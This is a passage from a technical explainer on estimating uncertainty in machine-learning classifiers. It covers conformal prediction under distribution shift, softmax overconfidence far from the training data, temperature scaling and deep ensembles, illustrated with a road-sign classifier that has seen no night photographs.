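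λ = Op_1 × λ_1 + Op_2 × λ_2 + … + Op_m × λ_m,

where Op_i is the probability that an input in use falls into cell i, and λ_i is the share of inputs in that cell that the model gets wrong.

Both sets of numbers in the sum are hard to obtain. To estimate the Op_i, Dong and colleagues fit a density to data they assume represents actual use. To estimate the λ_i, they draw random inputs from each cell, run the model on them and compare its answers with the cell's correct label. Nobody has to label these inputs, because they all take the label of the known example in their cell. That label should be right for the whole cell, since Dong and colleagues make the cells smaller than the distance between examples with different labels.

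They demonstrated the method on a challenge from the rail company Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and did the same kind of analysis on two artificial sets of points.

| Set of points | Test error | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.8% | 0.49% |
| Artificial, sparse | 8.0% | 0.83% |
| Artificial, dense | 0.79% | 0.52% |

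The estimates are lower than the test errors, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse set. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the robustness of the models, whose answers rarely change within a cell. But many cells contain no labelled point, and for those they assume that the model's most common prediction is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the cell counts as free of errors. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions, and suggest paying people to label such cells. If the test points were representative of use, the 8% test error seems more believable than the 0.83% estimate.

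Dong and colleagues applied the method to models they had trained in the ordinary way on two standard image collections. The average failure rate over cells, with every cell counted equally, was higher than the test error because small disturbances to the pixels caused mistakes that the test set had missed.

But a grid over all pictures would have far too many cells. So Dong and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers before fitting the density, and examine only a random selection of cells around pictures they already have. The road-sign developers have no night pictures, so they would have no night cells to examine. And if they fitted the operational profile to their daytime photographs, it would give night a probability near zero, so night would add almost nothing to the sum even if someone knew the error rate there.

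### Kinds of input seen only once

It is possible to estimate how often a completely new kind of input will turn up without knowing what it will be. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing. According to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012), they worked on this type of problem while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers in the Second World War. Their estimate is

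chance that the next input is of an unseen kind ≈ f_1 / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f_1 is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once.

Suppose a developer has ten photographs: five clear, three rainy, one snowy and one of a sign with a sticker. Two kinds occur only once, so the estimated chance that the eleventh photograph shows a new kind is 2/10, or 20%. This is reasonable because, if the developer removed each photograph in turn and compared it with the other nine, only the snowy one and the sticker would be of a kind not found among the rest. If the photographs are independent draws from actual use, the next one should show a new kind about as often.

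The estimate is rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the estimate's average squared error is at most about 0.618/n for a sample of size n, whatever the distribution. For 1,000 photographs, this means a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a 1% chance of novelty from a 20% chance, but not to show that novelty is rarer than one in a thousand.

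Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to kinds of input that have occurred too rarely for anyone to rely on the model for them. They define the blind-spot mass as the share of use that falls on kinds seen fewer than τ times, where the user chooses τ. With τ = 5, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% both for wearable motion sensor data and for 275 hospital admissions.

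The blind-spot mass depends heavily on what counts as a kind. In one collection of sensor data, Pal and colleagues first counted 14 kinds, one for each activity, such as walking. When they also distinguished sensor tilt and movement intensity, they had 78 kinds, and the blind-spot mass rose. The 95% comes from an even finer division. If every photograph were its own kind, the blind-spot mass would be 100% for any model. For their reported results, Pal and colleagues also set the probability of each kind equal to its share of the sample, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero. The 95% therefore describes how thinly the existing data are spread and is not really a Good-Turing estimate.

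Good-Turing estimates help with rare things that could have appeared in the collected data, such as signs with stickers. They do not help with signs at night, because daytime photographs, however many there are, contain no evidence that night exists. They also estimate only the chance of meeting something new, not the chance that the model will get it wrong.

### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

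Conformal prediction takes a different approach. Instead of one label with an uncertainty attached, the user gets a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. An uncertain input should then produce a larger set. The method goes back to work by Vovk and others in the late 1990s. The common form today is split conformal prediction, and for 90% coverage with 99 labelled photographs it works like this:

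1. Set aside 99 labelled photographs that played no part in training (the calibration set).
2. Give each one a score for how badly the model's output fits the right label, such as one minus the softmax probability of that label.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The rule for the position is 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounded up if necessary.
4. For a new photograph, compute the score of every possible label and return all labels with a score at or below the threshold.

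Suppose the threshold is 0.9, which would be high for a classifier as good as this one. The set then contains every label with a softmax probability of at least 10%. If the classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 86.7% for a limit of 30, 11.7% for 50 and 1.6% for 80, the set contains 30 and 50.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 photographs (the 99 old ones and the new one) is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the score of the new photograph's right label is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It is among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100, and in that case the right label is in the set. This holds for any model, though a bad model produces larger sets to get the same 90% coverage. The argument fails for a night photograph, because it could not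 have been drawn as one of the 99 old ones.

However, the 90% is only marginal coverage. If 2% of road-sign photographs are snowy, 92% coverage on the clear ones is enough to reach 90% overall, even if the prediction set is wrong for every snowy one. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case, in which a model has memorised the 90% of a population that it saw in training and fails on the rest. Its prediction sets reach 90% coverage but are useless for the people who were not in the training data.

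### Why no method can cover every single input

Conditional coverage, which here means at least 90% coverage for each photograph x separately, would be much better. Vovk in 2012, and Lei and Wasserman in 2014, proved that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) show in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that when the prediction is a number, any method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every input. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a version that also applies to labels. At every input, each possible label must be in the set with a probability of at least 90%, so a driver would be shown at least 90% of the catalogue of road signs on average.

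Given a photograph x and a label such as "stop", we can imagine a world identical to the real one except in a tiny region around x, where every sign is a stop sign. If the region is small enough, the calibration photographs will almost certainly include none from it, so they look the same in both worlds. In the imagined world, the method has to include "stop" at x at least 90% of the time. Since it has the same calibration photographs to work from in the real world, it has to do the same there. The argument works for every label and every photograph.

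The proof assumes that every individual input has probability zero. Digital photographs break this assumption because there are finitely many of them, but there are so many that the same picture almost never occurs twice, so the practical difficulty is much the same. A more important way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes. Barber and colleagues note that under such smoothness assumptions, methods can approach coverage at each input as the amount of data grows. Such an assumption would rule out the imagined world in advance, but the calibration data cannot confirm that the assumption is true.

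Barber and colleagues also asked whether a weaker guarantee is possible, such as 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. They proved that essentially no method does better than the crude solution of demanding 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell on one subgroup of 10%, its failure rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. But this makes the prediction sets very large. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) replaces the guarantee for each input with a limit on an average over inputs in which large failures count more.

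One can achieve coverage for a few groups chosen in advance by calibrating each group separately. With the 20 snowy photographs and 90% coverage, the threshold is the 19th smallest score, because 0.9 × 21 = 18.9, which is rounded up. For 99% coverage, it would have to be the 21st smallest of 20 scores, so by convention it is infinite and the set contains every sign type. Such a set includes the correct type but gives the driver no information. With no night photographs, the same happens at night for any level of coverage above zero.

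Groups can also come from an uncertainty wrapper. *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) compared conformal prediction, the wrapper and a combination of the two. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainties for single answers, which conformal prediction was not designed to provide. For prediction sets, the combination was best at adapting set size to the input and at maintaining coverage across different kinds of input.

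### Prediction sets when the inputs change

Much of the recent research tries to keep some guarantee when new inputs come from a different distribution. According to *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026), this research began with a 2019 paper by Tibshirani and others that combined conformal prediction with importance weights. Each calibration score counts in proportion to its weight. The new photograph also gets a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite because the true score is unknown. If the weights are right, 90% coverage holds on average over the new distribution.

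*Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the algorithm and shows that it stops being informative when the calibration photographs hold less than 90% of the total weight, because the threshold is then infinite. Suppose 97 of the 99 calibration photographs are clear and two are snowy, and the car is on the mountain pass. The calibration weights add up to 97 × 0.51 + 2 × 25 ≈ 99.5. A new snowy photograph adds 25, which is 20% of the new total and leaves the calibration photographs with only 80%. The threshold is therefore infinite, and the set for every snowy sign contains all sign types. With 1,000 calibration photographs, 20 of them snowy, the new photograph would hold only 2.4% of the weight and the threshold would be finite.

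Papers from 2026 have refined this guarantee in several ways, but it is still an average over inputs. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) explicitly does not require the chosen coverage at every input, or for one particular calibration set. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, addresses the second gap. A user who aims for somewhat higher coverage can be confident that the calibration set at hand is good enough. In one example, inputs from one region are 21 times as common in use as in the calibration data, and bounds based on the largest weight effectively divide the size of the calibration set by 21. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, address the usual case, where the weights are estimated, by bounding the actual failure rate in terms of the error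 in the weights and any change in the relation between inputs and outcomes.

Without weights, a user can still get a guarantee by assuming a limit on the size of the change. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a simple version. If the new distribution is within a total variation distance of ρ from the old one, meaning that no event differs in probability by more than ρ, then coverage of 1 − α under the old distribution becomes at least 1 − α − ρ under the new one. If a fifth of the photographs are taken at night, ρ is 0.2, and 90% coverage becomes at least 70%. This is one of the few guarantees that apply to night photographs, but it would still hold if the sets were wrong for every one of them. For a car that drives only at night, ρ is 1 and no coverage is guaranteed.

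Other methods use data from the new situation. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) takes unlabelled inputs and uses the model's own predictions as labels. In experiments on small images, this reduced the loss of coverage but produced larger prediction sets. The guarantees depend on a limit on how far the inputs have moved and on how well the classifier did on the original data. Calibrating a model with its own answers is risky because confident mistakes look like correct answers, as they do in the empty cells of Dong and colleagues.

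Zhou and colleagues instead assume a small labelled sample from the new population, and make no assumption about how that population differs from the old one. They use half of the sample to train an audit model, which predicts whether the original model's answer is right. Its inputs can include the photograph, the softmax confidence and the disagreement within an ensemble. A perfect audit model would output the probability that the answer at x is correct, which is 1 − u(x). A real one only estimates this probability, so they use the other half of the sample to calibrate prediction sets that take that estimate into account. These sets have guaranteed average coverage in the new population, and in experiments they covered the difficult cases much better than existing methods did. For the road signs, someone would first have to photograph signs at night and label them.

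## Why is a classifier's own confidence unreliable far from its training data?

The road-sign classifier outputs a softmax confidence for every photograph, day or night, so this confidence needs no extra labels, unlike an audit model. On familiar photographs, it is a useful signal and surprisingly hard to improve on. Far from the training data, however, it can approach 100% without any evidence, so one minus the confidence is not a good value of u(x) for all inputs.

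### Confidence from a straight line

Take a simpler classifier that only has to tell red stop signs from blue parking signs. With two classes, the softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the two scores:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)).

Suppose the gap in favour of "stop" is twice the redness of the picture, on a scale where a typical stop sign has a redness of 1 and a typical parking sign −1. A typical stop sign then has a gap of 2 and gets 88% confidence. An input with a redness of 5 is five times as far out in the same direction, so its gap is 10 and its confidence is 99.995%.

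No training photograph had a redness near 5, so the extra confidence comes entirely from extending a straight line. The line may be right, since very red signs could be even more likely to be stop signs. But a red lorry that fills the whole picture would get the same 99.995% confidence.

### The far-away theorem

Most image classifiers have many layers and don't compute a single straight line. But Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large family of them behaves like one far enough out. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, is a very common building block that outputs max(0, t) for an input t. A network built from ReLUs and linear steps divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Within each region, the score of class k is a linear function of the input,

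score of class k = v_k · x + a_k,

where the slope v_k and the constant a_k can differ from region to region.

The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same slope in any region, which Hein and colleagues expect of practically any normally trained network. Then for almost every input x there is a class k such that

softmax probability of class k at αx → 1 as α → ∞.

Here αx is the input with every pixel value multiplied by α.

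The proof multiplies the input x by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves. There, the score of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, so the score of the class with the largest v_k · x eventually exceeds every other score by a gap that grows linearly with α. The softmax probability of that class is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes, and it approaches 1 because every term in the sum shrinks to zero. The word "almost" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the largest v_k · x.

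Some classifiers avoid this defect. In a radial basis function network, each score is a sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues proved that such a network gives every class nearly the same probability when an input is far from all the examples. Bayesian methods can also lower a ReLU network's confidence far from its training data.

Hein and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by a growing factor until a network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on colour images. Most of the scaled images were no longer valid, because their pixel values exceeded the maximum. When they capped these values at the maximum, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence.

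They also tried to fix the defect by penalising confidence, during training, on noise and on the most misleading images close to it. For a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, this lowered average confidence on photographs of house numbers from 80% to 26% without making the network less accurate on its own task. Average confidence stayed at 76% on photographs of other kinds of object, which look more like the training data.

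### Entropy and several models

Another uncertainty score might avoid the problem. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines four: the highest softmax probability, entropy, the variance of the class probabilities across several networks, and mutual information, which measures how much the networks' predictions differ. The paper lets one input feature grow without limit while the others stay fixed. In a table of medical measurements, for example, one value might be far too large because someone entered it in the wrong unit.

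The theorem requires every class score to keep changing as the feature grows, in the region where the input ends up. If there are several networks, this must hold for each one. Each of the four uncertainty scores then settles at a fixed value, so moving further from the training data no longer raises the uncertainty. For a single network, that value is complete certainty if the class scores also change at different rates.

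When the predictions of several networks are averaged, the fixed value need not be low. If three of five networks end up certain of "stop" and two of "give way", the average prediction is 60% to 40%, with an entropy of 0.97 bits out of a possible 1, so the far-away input is correctly marked as uncertain. If all five agree on "stop", the entropy is zero. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such methods cannot reliably identify out-of-distribution inputs. The theorem supports this in that a high value is not guaranteed, but it does not show that the value will be low.

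The experiments used artificial data consisting of two interlocking crescents of points on a plane. A single network, an ordinary ensemble and a network with randomly disabled units all had large, open-ended areas of constant uncertainty beyond the points. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ. Uncertainty kept changing along the boundaries between classes. The theorem's condition fails where a boundary runs parallel to the growing feature, because moving along the boundary does not change the prediction.

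### Temperature scaling

Developers often correct overconfidence after training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but much worse calibrated. They suggest a reason: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number T before the softmax:

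probability of class i = exp(z_i/T) / (exp(z_1/T) + … + exp(z_m/T)).

The developers leave the network as it is and choose the T that makes the correct labels of some held-out photographs most probable. A T above 1 lowers confidence. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0 for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 give probabilities of 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6% with T = 1, but 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% with T = 2. Accuracy stays the same because T does not change the order of the classes.

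Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. With temperature scaling, a classifier still becomes overconfident far from its training data, only at a greater distance, as the stop-sign example shows.

| Redness | Score gap | Confidence | Confidence with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 20 | over 99.9999% | 99.995% |

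With T = 2, the classifier reaches 99.995% confidence at a redness of 10 instead of 5. Any other fixed T would also only move that point, because the gap grows without limit.

Temperature scaling can also fail on ordinary photographs. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise 25 broad categories, such as dogs and fungi, from 383 subtypes, then tested them on 3,872 other subtypes of the same categories. A standard image network was 91% accurate on the familiar subtypes and 61% accurate on the new ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93% to 82%. Recalibrating on the familiar subtypes reduced but did not remove the difference in calibration between familiar and new subtypes.

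Larger changes can make the correction useless or harmful. In an experiment with models for satellite images, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that a temperature fitted on clear images hardly changed the calibration error (the average difference between confidence and accuracy) under cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that corrections made after training helped on familiar images and under mild changes, but could leave a model worse calibrated than no correction when the change was severe. This can happen when a network is underconfident on familiar data, because the fitted T is then below 1 and raises confidence everywhere, including where the network is already overconfident.

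### A hard baseline to beat

Softmax confidence can still rank inputs correctly when its values are wrong. In 2017 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel showed that the highest softmax probability separates right answers from wrong ones well above chance, and it became the standard baseline. Researchers usually measure how well confidence separates the two with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

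Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared such scores on four networks and four image collections. Softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.876. Other scores computed from the same output ranged from 0.784 to 0.874. They also checked whether each answer stayed the same under six small changes to the picture, such as a rotation of two degrees. This took 8 to 15 times as much computation and scored only 0.819. In another group of networks, averaging the predictions for flipped and slightly shifted copies narrowly beat softmax confidence, 0.939 to 0.920.

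The developers of the road-sign classifier could therefore send its least confident daytime predictions to a person and probably catch many of the errors. But a good ranking does not give the value of u(x). If a classifier assigned 99% confidence to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, but it would assign an uncertainty of only 2% to answers that were all wrong. Temperature scaling can correct the values on familiar data but hardly changes the order.

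The ranking can also get worse on new inputs. Su and colleagues found that the AUROC fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on unseen subtypes in three of their four main groups of images. The problem was worse when Kalita and Singh deliberately altered images slightly to cause errors. Softmax confidence separated clean images from altered ones with an AUROC of 0.37, so the altered images usually had the higher confidence. Checking whether the answer stayed the same after small changes gave an AUROC of 0.83, which made the extra computation worthwhile here.

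### Real images and the theorem

The far-away theorem covers inputs with unlimited values, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It fits night photographs especially poorly. If black counts as zero, darkening a picture moves it towards the origin, while the theorem concerns inputs moving away from it. Their experiment with values cut back to the valid range shows that classifiers can also be unjustifiably confident about valid images, but those images were noise that no car camera would produce.

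Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, argue that researchers have drawn the wrong intuition from diagrams with two input features. In such a diagram, the obvious way to make an input unfamiliar is to make its values larger. An unfamiliar photograph, however, usually has ordinary pixel values but lacks the patterns a deep network has learned to detect. The values in the network's last layer then tend to be small or in unusual combinations, which usually lowers the confidence.

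They trained a network on each of five image collections and used the other four as unfamiliar images. Entropy separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 88.4%, which is 11.6 percentage points short of perfect. They attribute 4.2 of those points to overconfident extrapolation and ambiguous familiar images combined. They attribute the other 7.4 to overlap, where the network gives a familiar and an unfamiliar image nearly the same values in its last layer, so no formula applied to the output can separate them. This split is only an estimate, because they counted everything that a fitted density missed as overlap. The test was also fairly easy. For example, a network trained on digits was tested on images of clothing. Such results depend heavily on which images researchers choose.

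Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found almost the reverse of the theorem. Across eight datasets, as inputs became less familiar, predictions tended to move towards the proportions of the labels in the training data. If 10% of the road-sign photographs used for training showed stop signs, a sufficiently strange photograph would get a probability of about 10% for "stop". The researchers attribute this to the same weak signals in the later layers, so the network's constants determine the output. They also found exceptions, including deliberately misleading inputs, and cannot yet predict when the pattern will hold.

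The study by Su and colleagues, in which confidence fell much less than accuracy, includes two of the collections that Kang and colleagues used. The findings are compatible because confidence often falls on unfamiliar images, but not far enough. Su and colleagues also compared new subtypes with familiar images that they had blurred or otherwise degraded until accuracy fell by the same amount. In the test with 25 categories, where accuracy fell by about 30 points, confidence fell by 19 points on the degraded images and by 11 on the new subtypes. A dark, grainy photograph of a known sign may therefore lower the road-sign classifier's confidence more than a clear photograph of a redesigned sign, but confidence would probably be too high in both cases.

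## How do ensembles estimate uncertainty, and when do they miss it?

An ensemble estimates uncertainty from the differences between the answers of separately trained networks. If the road-sign developers trained their network a second time, from different random starting weights, the two networks would probably agree on nearly every daytime photograph. At night they might give different answers, which would suggest that the daytime photographs did not determine how to read a sign in the dark. An ensemble needs no labels beyond the training set and gives a value for any input, but it detects uncertainty only where the networks differ.

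### Five networks instead of one

Most later work builds on the deep ensemble, a method that Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) set out in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. For a classifier, it works like this:

1. Choose a network that outputs probabilities, and a training loss that is lowest on average when those probabilities are the true ones. (Statisticians call this a proper scoring rule. The usual loss for classifiers qualifies, and so does the Brier score.)
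2. Make five copies of the network, each with different random starting weights.
3. Train each copy separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
4. Run all five on a new photograph and average their probabilities.

Many older ensembles trained each member on a random resample of the training data. A resample of the same size contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling made their ensembles worse. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples made the members different enough. The researchers also tried training on additional, slightly altered images that were likely to confuse the network, which helped on some datasets but not others.

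If the task is to predict a number, each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the ensemble combines them:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means.

Averaging the networks' predictions makes them more accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, so no answer could be right. The entropy of the averaged prediction on letters rose as they added networks. It rose much more slowly for dropout sampling, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off.

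### Total uncertainty and disagreement

The predictions of several networks make it possible to split the entropy into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members' predictions + disagreement.

The disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is how much the uncertainty about the label would fall, on average, if we learned which member was right. It also equals the average divergence of each member's prediction from the average prediction, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

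Suppose that three networks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a sign is a 30, and that the only alternative is a 50. The average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The networks' individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65 bits, and the remaining 0.35 bits come from disagreement between the networks.

| Photograph | Probabilities of a 30 | Total | Average entropy | Disagreement |
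|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden sign | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| Night sign, networks differ | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| Night sign, networks agree | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Researchers usually interpret the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic. This interpretation fits the half-hidden sign, where all three networks have learned that the chances are even. It also makes some sense where the networks differ at night, because they can't all be right about the probability. But if the sign in the last row is a 50, the ensemble is wrong and neither part of the formula shows it.

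### Is the split a clean one?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the mathematics but reject the usual interpretation of the two parts. In their simplest example, which is similar to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's, an observer knows nothing about a coin's bias. The formula splits the observer's 1 bit of uncertainty about the next toss into 0.72 bits of aleatoric and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. It seems odd to attribute most of the uncertainty to chance when, for all the observer knows, the coin has two heads and chance plays no part.

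Disagreement reaches its maximum of 1 bit only when an observer puts half their belief on "certainly heads" and half on "certainly tails". That observer has ruled out every fair or slightly biased coin, and so knows more than someone who knows nothing. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict between hypotheses, not ignorance.

They also tested the split on real networks. The randomness in a collection of images does not depend on how many of them a network has trained on, so a good estimate of aleatoric uncertainty should not start high and fall as training data are added. They trained a deep ensemble of ten networks and one Bayesian method on between 1% and 100% of two image collections, and the estimate did fall this way in three of the four combinations of method and collection. In another test, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and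 then showed them irregular polygons. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate rose along with its disagreement, although a polygon has no inherent randomness.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) explains such results by treating both parts as estimates. People want to know how far the model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited further data. The formula estimates this from the model's own predictions of those data, which may be poor when the model has seen little data. In simple examples with exact calculations, the estimates were sometimes far off after a few observations and improved as data accumulated. The true reduction also depends on which data someone would collect, as in Young's case of the two inputs.

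On this view, 0.72 bits is a reasonable guess about the coin, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measurement. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that disagreement was still better than total entropy for choosing which examples to label next, even where it was the worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) discusses another measure of disagreement, which compares every member with every other member instead of with the average. For the probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 it gives about 1.27 bits. That is more than the total entropy, so it no longer represents a share of the total, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of members. The paper's own score uses only the two most probable classes, because differences over unlikely classes hardly matter to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.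 Changing the formula does not help with the networks that all give 0.99, since any measure of disagreement is zero when the members agree.

### Why networks differ away from the data

A small example shows where the disagreement comes from. Take again the classifier that separates red stop signs from blue parking signs, and add a second input, the amount of headlight glare:

score gap in favour of "stop" = a × redness + b × glare.

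All the training photographs were taken during the day and have a glare of zero. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. So training brings a to about 2 in every network but never changes b, which keeps its random starting value.

Suppose b is 1.5, 0 and −2.5 in three such networks. They agree on every daytime photograph. At night, a dim stop sign with a redness of 0.5 and a glare of 1 has score gaps of 2.5, 1 and −1.5, so the networks give "stop" probabilities of 92%, 73% and 18%. The ensemble's high uncertainty about this sign is appropriate, but it arises only because the starting values of b were far apart. If all three networks had started with b close to zero, they would all have given about 73%. Weight decay, a common technique that pulls every weight towards zero during training, would have the same effect.

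Young proved a general version of this for linear models with more weights than training examples. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input is

α² × (length of the part of the input that the training inputs do not cover)².

In the example, the uncovered part is the glare. The formula sensibly gives zero variance for inputs that the training data cover, and the variance grows with distance from them. But the scale of the variance is arbitrary, because doubling α quadruples it even though the data are the same. In Young's experiments with 20 examples and 60 weights, ensembles of 256 models matched the formula closely, but their variance was correct only when α happened to equal the spread of the true weights.

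Deep networks have another source of variety because many different weight settings fit the training data about equally well, and separate training runs tend to end in different ones. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, methods that reach several of these settings consistently give the best uncertainty estimates. However, the training loss measures only how well each network fits the training data, so nothing in it requires the networks to differ on other inputs.

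### Randomised prior functions

Ian Osband, John Aslanides and Albin Cassirer proposed a way to make networks differ in 2018. They were working on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error and needs to know what it has not yet tried. Each member of their ensemble is the sum of two networks:

output of member k = f_k(x) + β × p_k(x).

The network p_k has fixed random weights. Training adjusts only f_k, so that the sum fits the data. The number β scales the random part.

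In the stop-sign example, p_k would be a random combination of redness and glare, such as 0.4 × redness − 1.2 × glare. With β = 1, training brings the redness weight of f_k to 1.6, so the total is 2 as before. The daytime photographs contain no glare, so f_k learns nothing that would cancel the −1.2, and it remains in the sum. Another member's glare weight might be +0.9. Weight decay does not remove this difference because it acts only on f_k, not on the fixed network, so the members keep disagreeing about night signs however long they train.

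The developers still choose the amount of disagreement, but they now do so explicitly by setting β. They would choose a large β if they believed that signs at night could be very different from signs by day. For linear models, suitable versions of this procedure give exact samples from a Bayesian posterior, which is one reason many researchers treat ensembles as approximate Bayesian inference. Deep networks have no such guarantee. The trained part might extend its correction to the night signs and cancel the random part there too.

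### How well disagreement works in practice

Early tests favoured ensembles. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia, Emily Fertig and colleagues trained classifiers on clean images and tested them on images with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of intensity. They compared ensembles with single networks, temperature scaling, dropout sampling and several other methods. Calibration worsened for every method as corruption increased, but ensembles generally held up best, and about five members gave most of the benefit. Temperature scaling did well on clean images but fell behind on corrupted ones. Gillis and colleagues credit results like these with making ensembles the starting point for many newer methods.

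*Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that outline tumours on brain scans. On ordinary scans, an ensemble of three networks was only slightly better than a single network. On corrupted scans, the three networks disagreed more, but the single network's confidence did not reflect the corruption. The disagreement was still small in absolute terms, so a fixed alarm threshold would not have worked well. The comparison also used only one split of the data into training and test sets.

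In *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) studied networks that replace a slow simulation by predicting air pressure and friction on the surface of a car. They trained an ensemble of five networks on 3,252 fastbacks (cars whose roof slopes down to the tail), then tested it on 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estate cars.

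| Body style | Change in pressure error | Change in disagreement on pressure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | +3.7% | +0.7% | 0.56 |
| Estate | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.88 |

The changes are relative to the new fastbacks. The AUROC here measures how well disagreement separates the new style from fastbacks, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The ensemble could hardly distinguish notchbacks from fastbacks, but this did little harm because its predictions for notchbacks were almost as good. It detected most of the estates, and was better at this than the two other methods compared. However, its disagreement on the estates grew only a third as much as its error.

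The disagreement was also too small. Intervals that should have contained 95% of the true values contained only 68%, even for fastbacks. Tangsali and colleagues used 100 additional fastbacks to calibrate the intervals, widening them by a factor of 2.6 to 3.4. The intervals then contained about 95% of the true values for all three body styles, averaged over pressure and friction. So an ensemble can be useful after calibration, at least when the new inputs are not too different from the old ones. The road-sign developers could calibrate their ensemble on daytime photographs, but they would have to assume that the correction also applied at night.

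### One larger network

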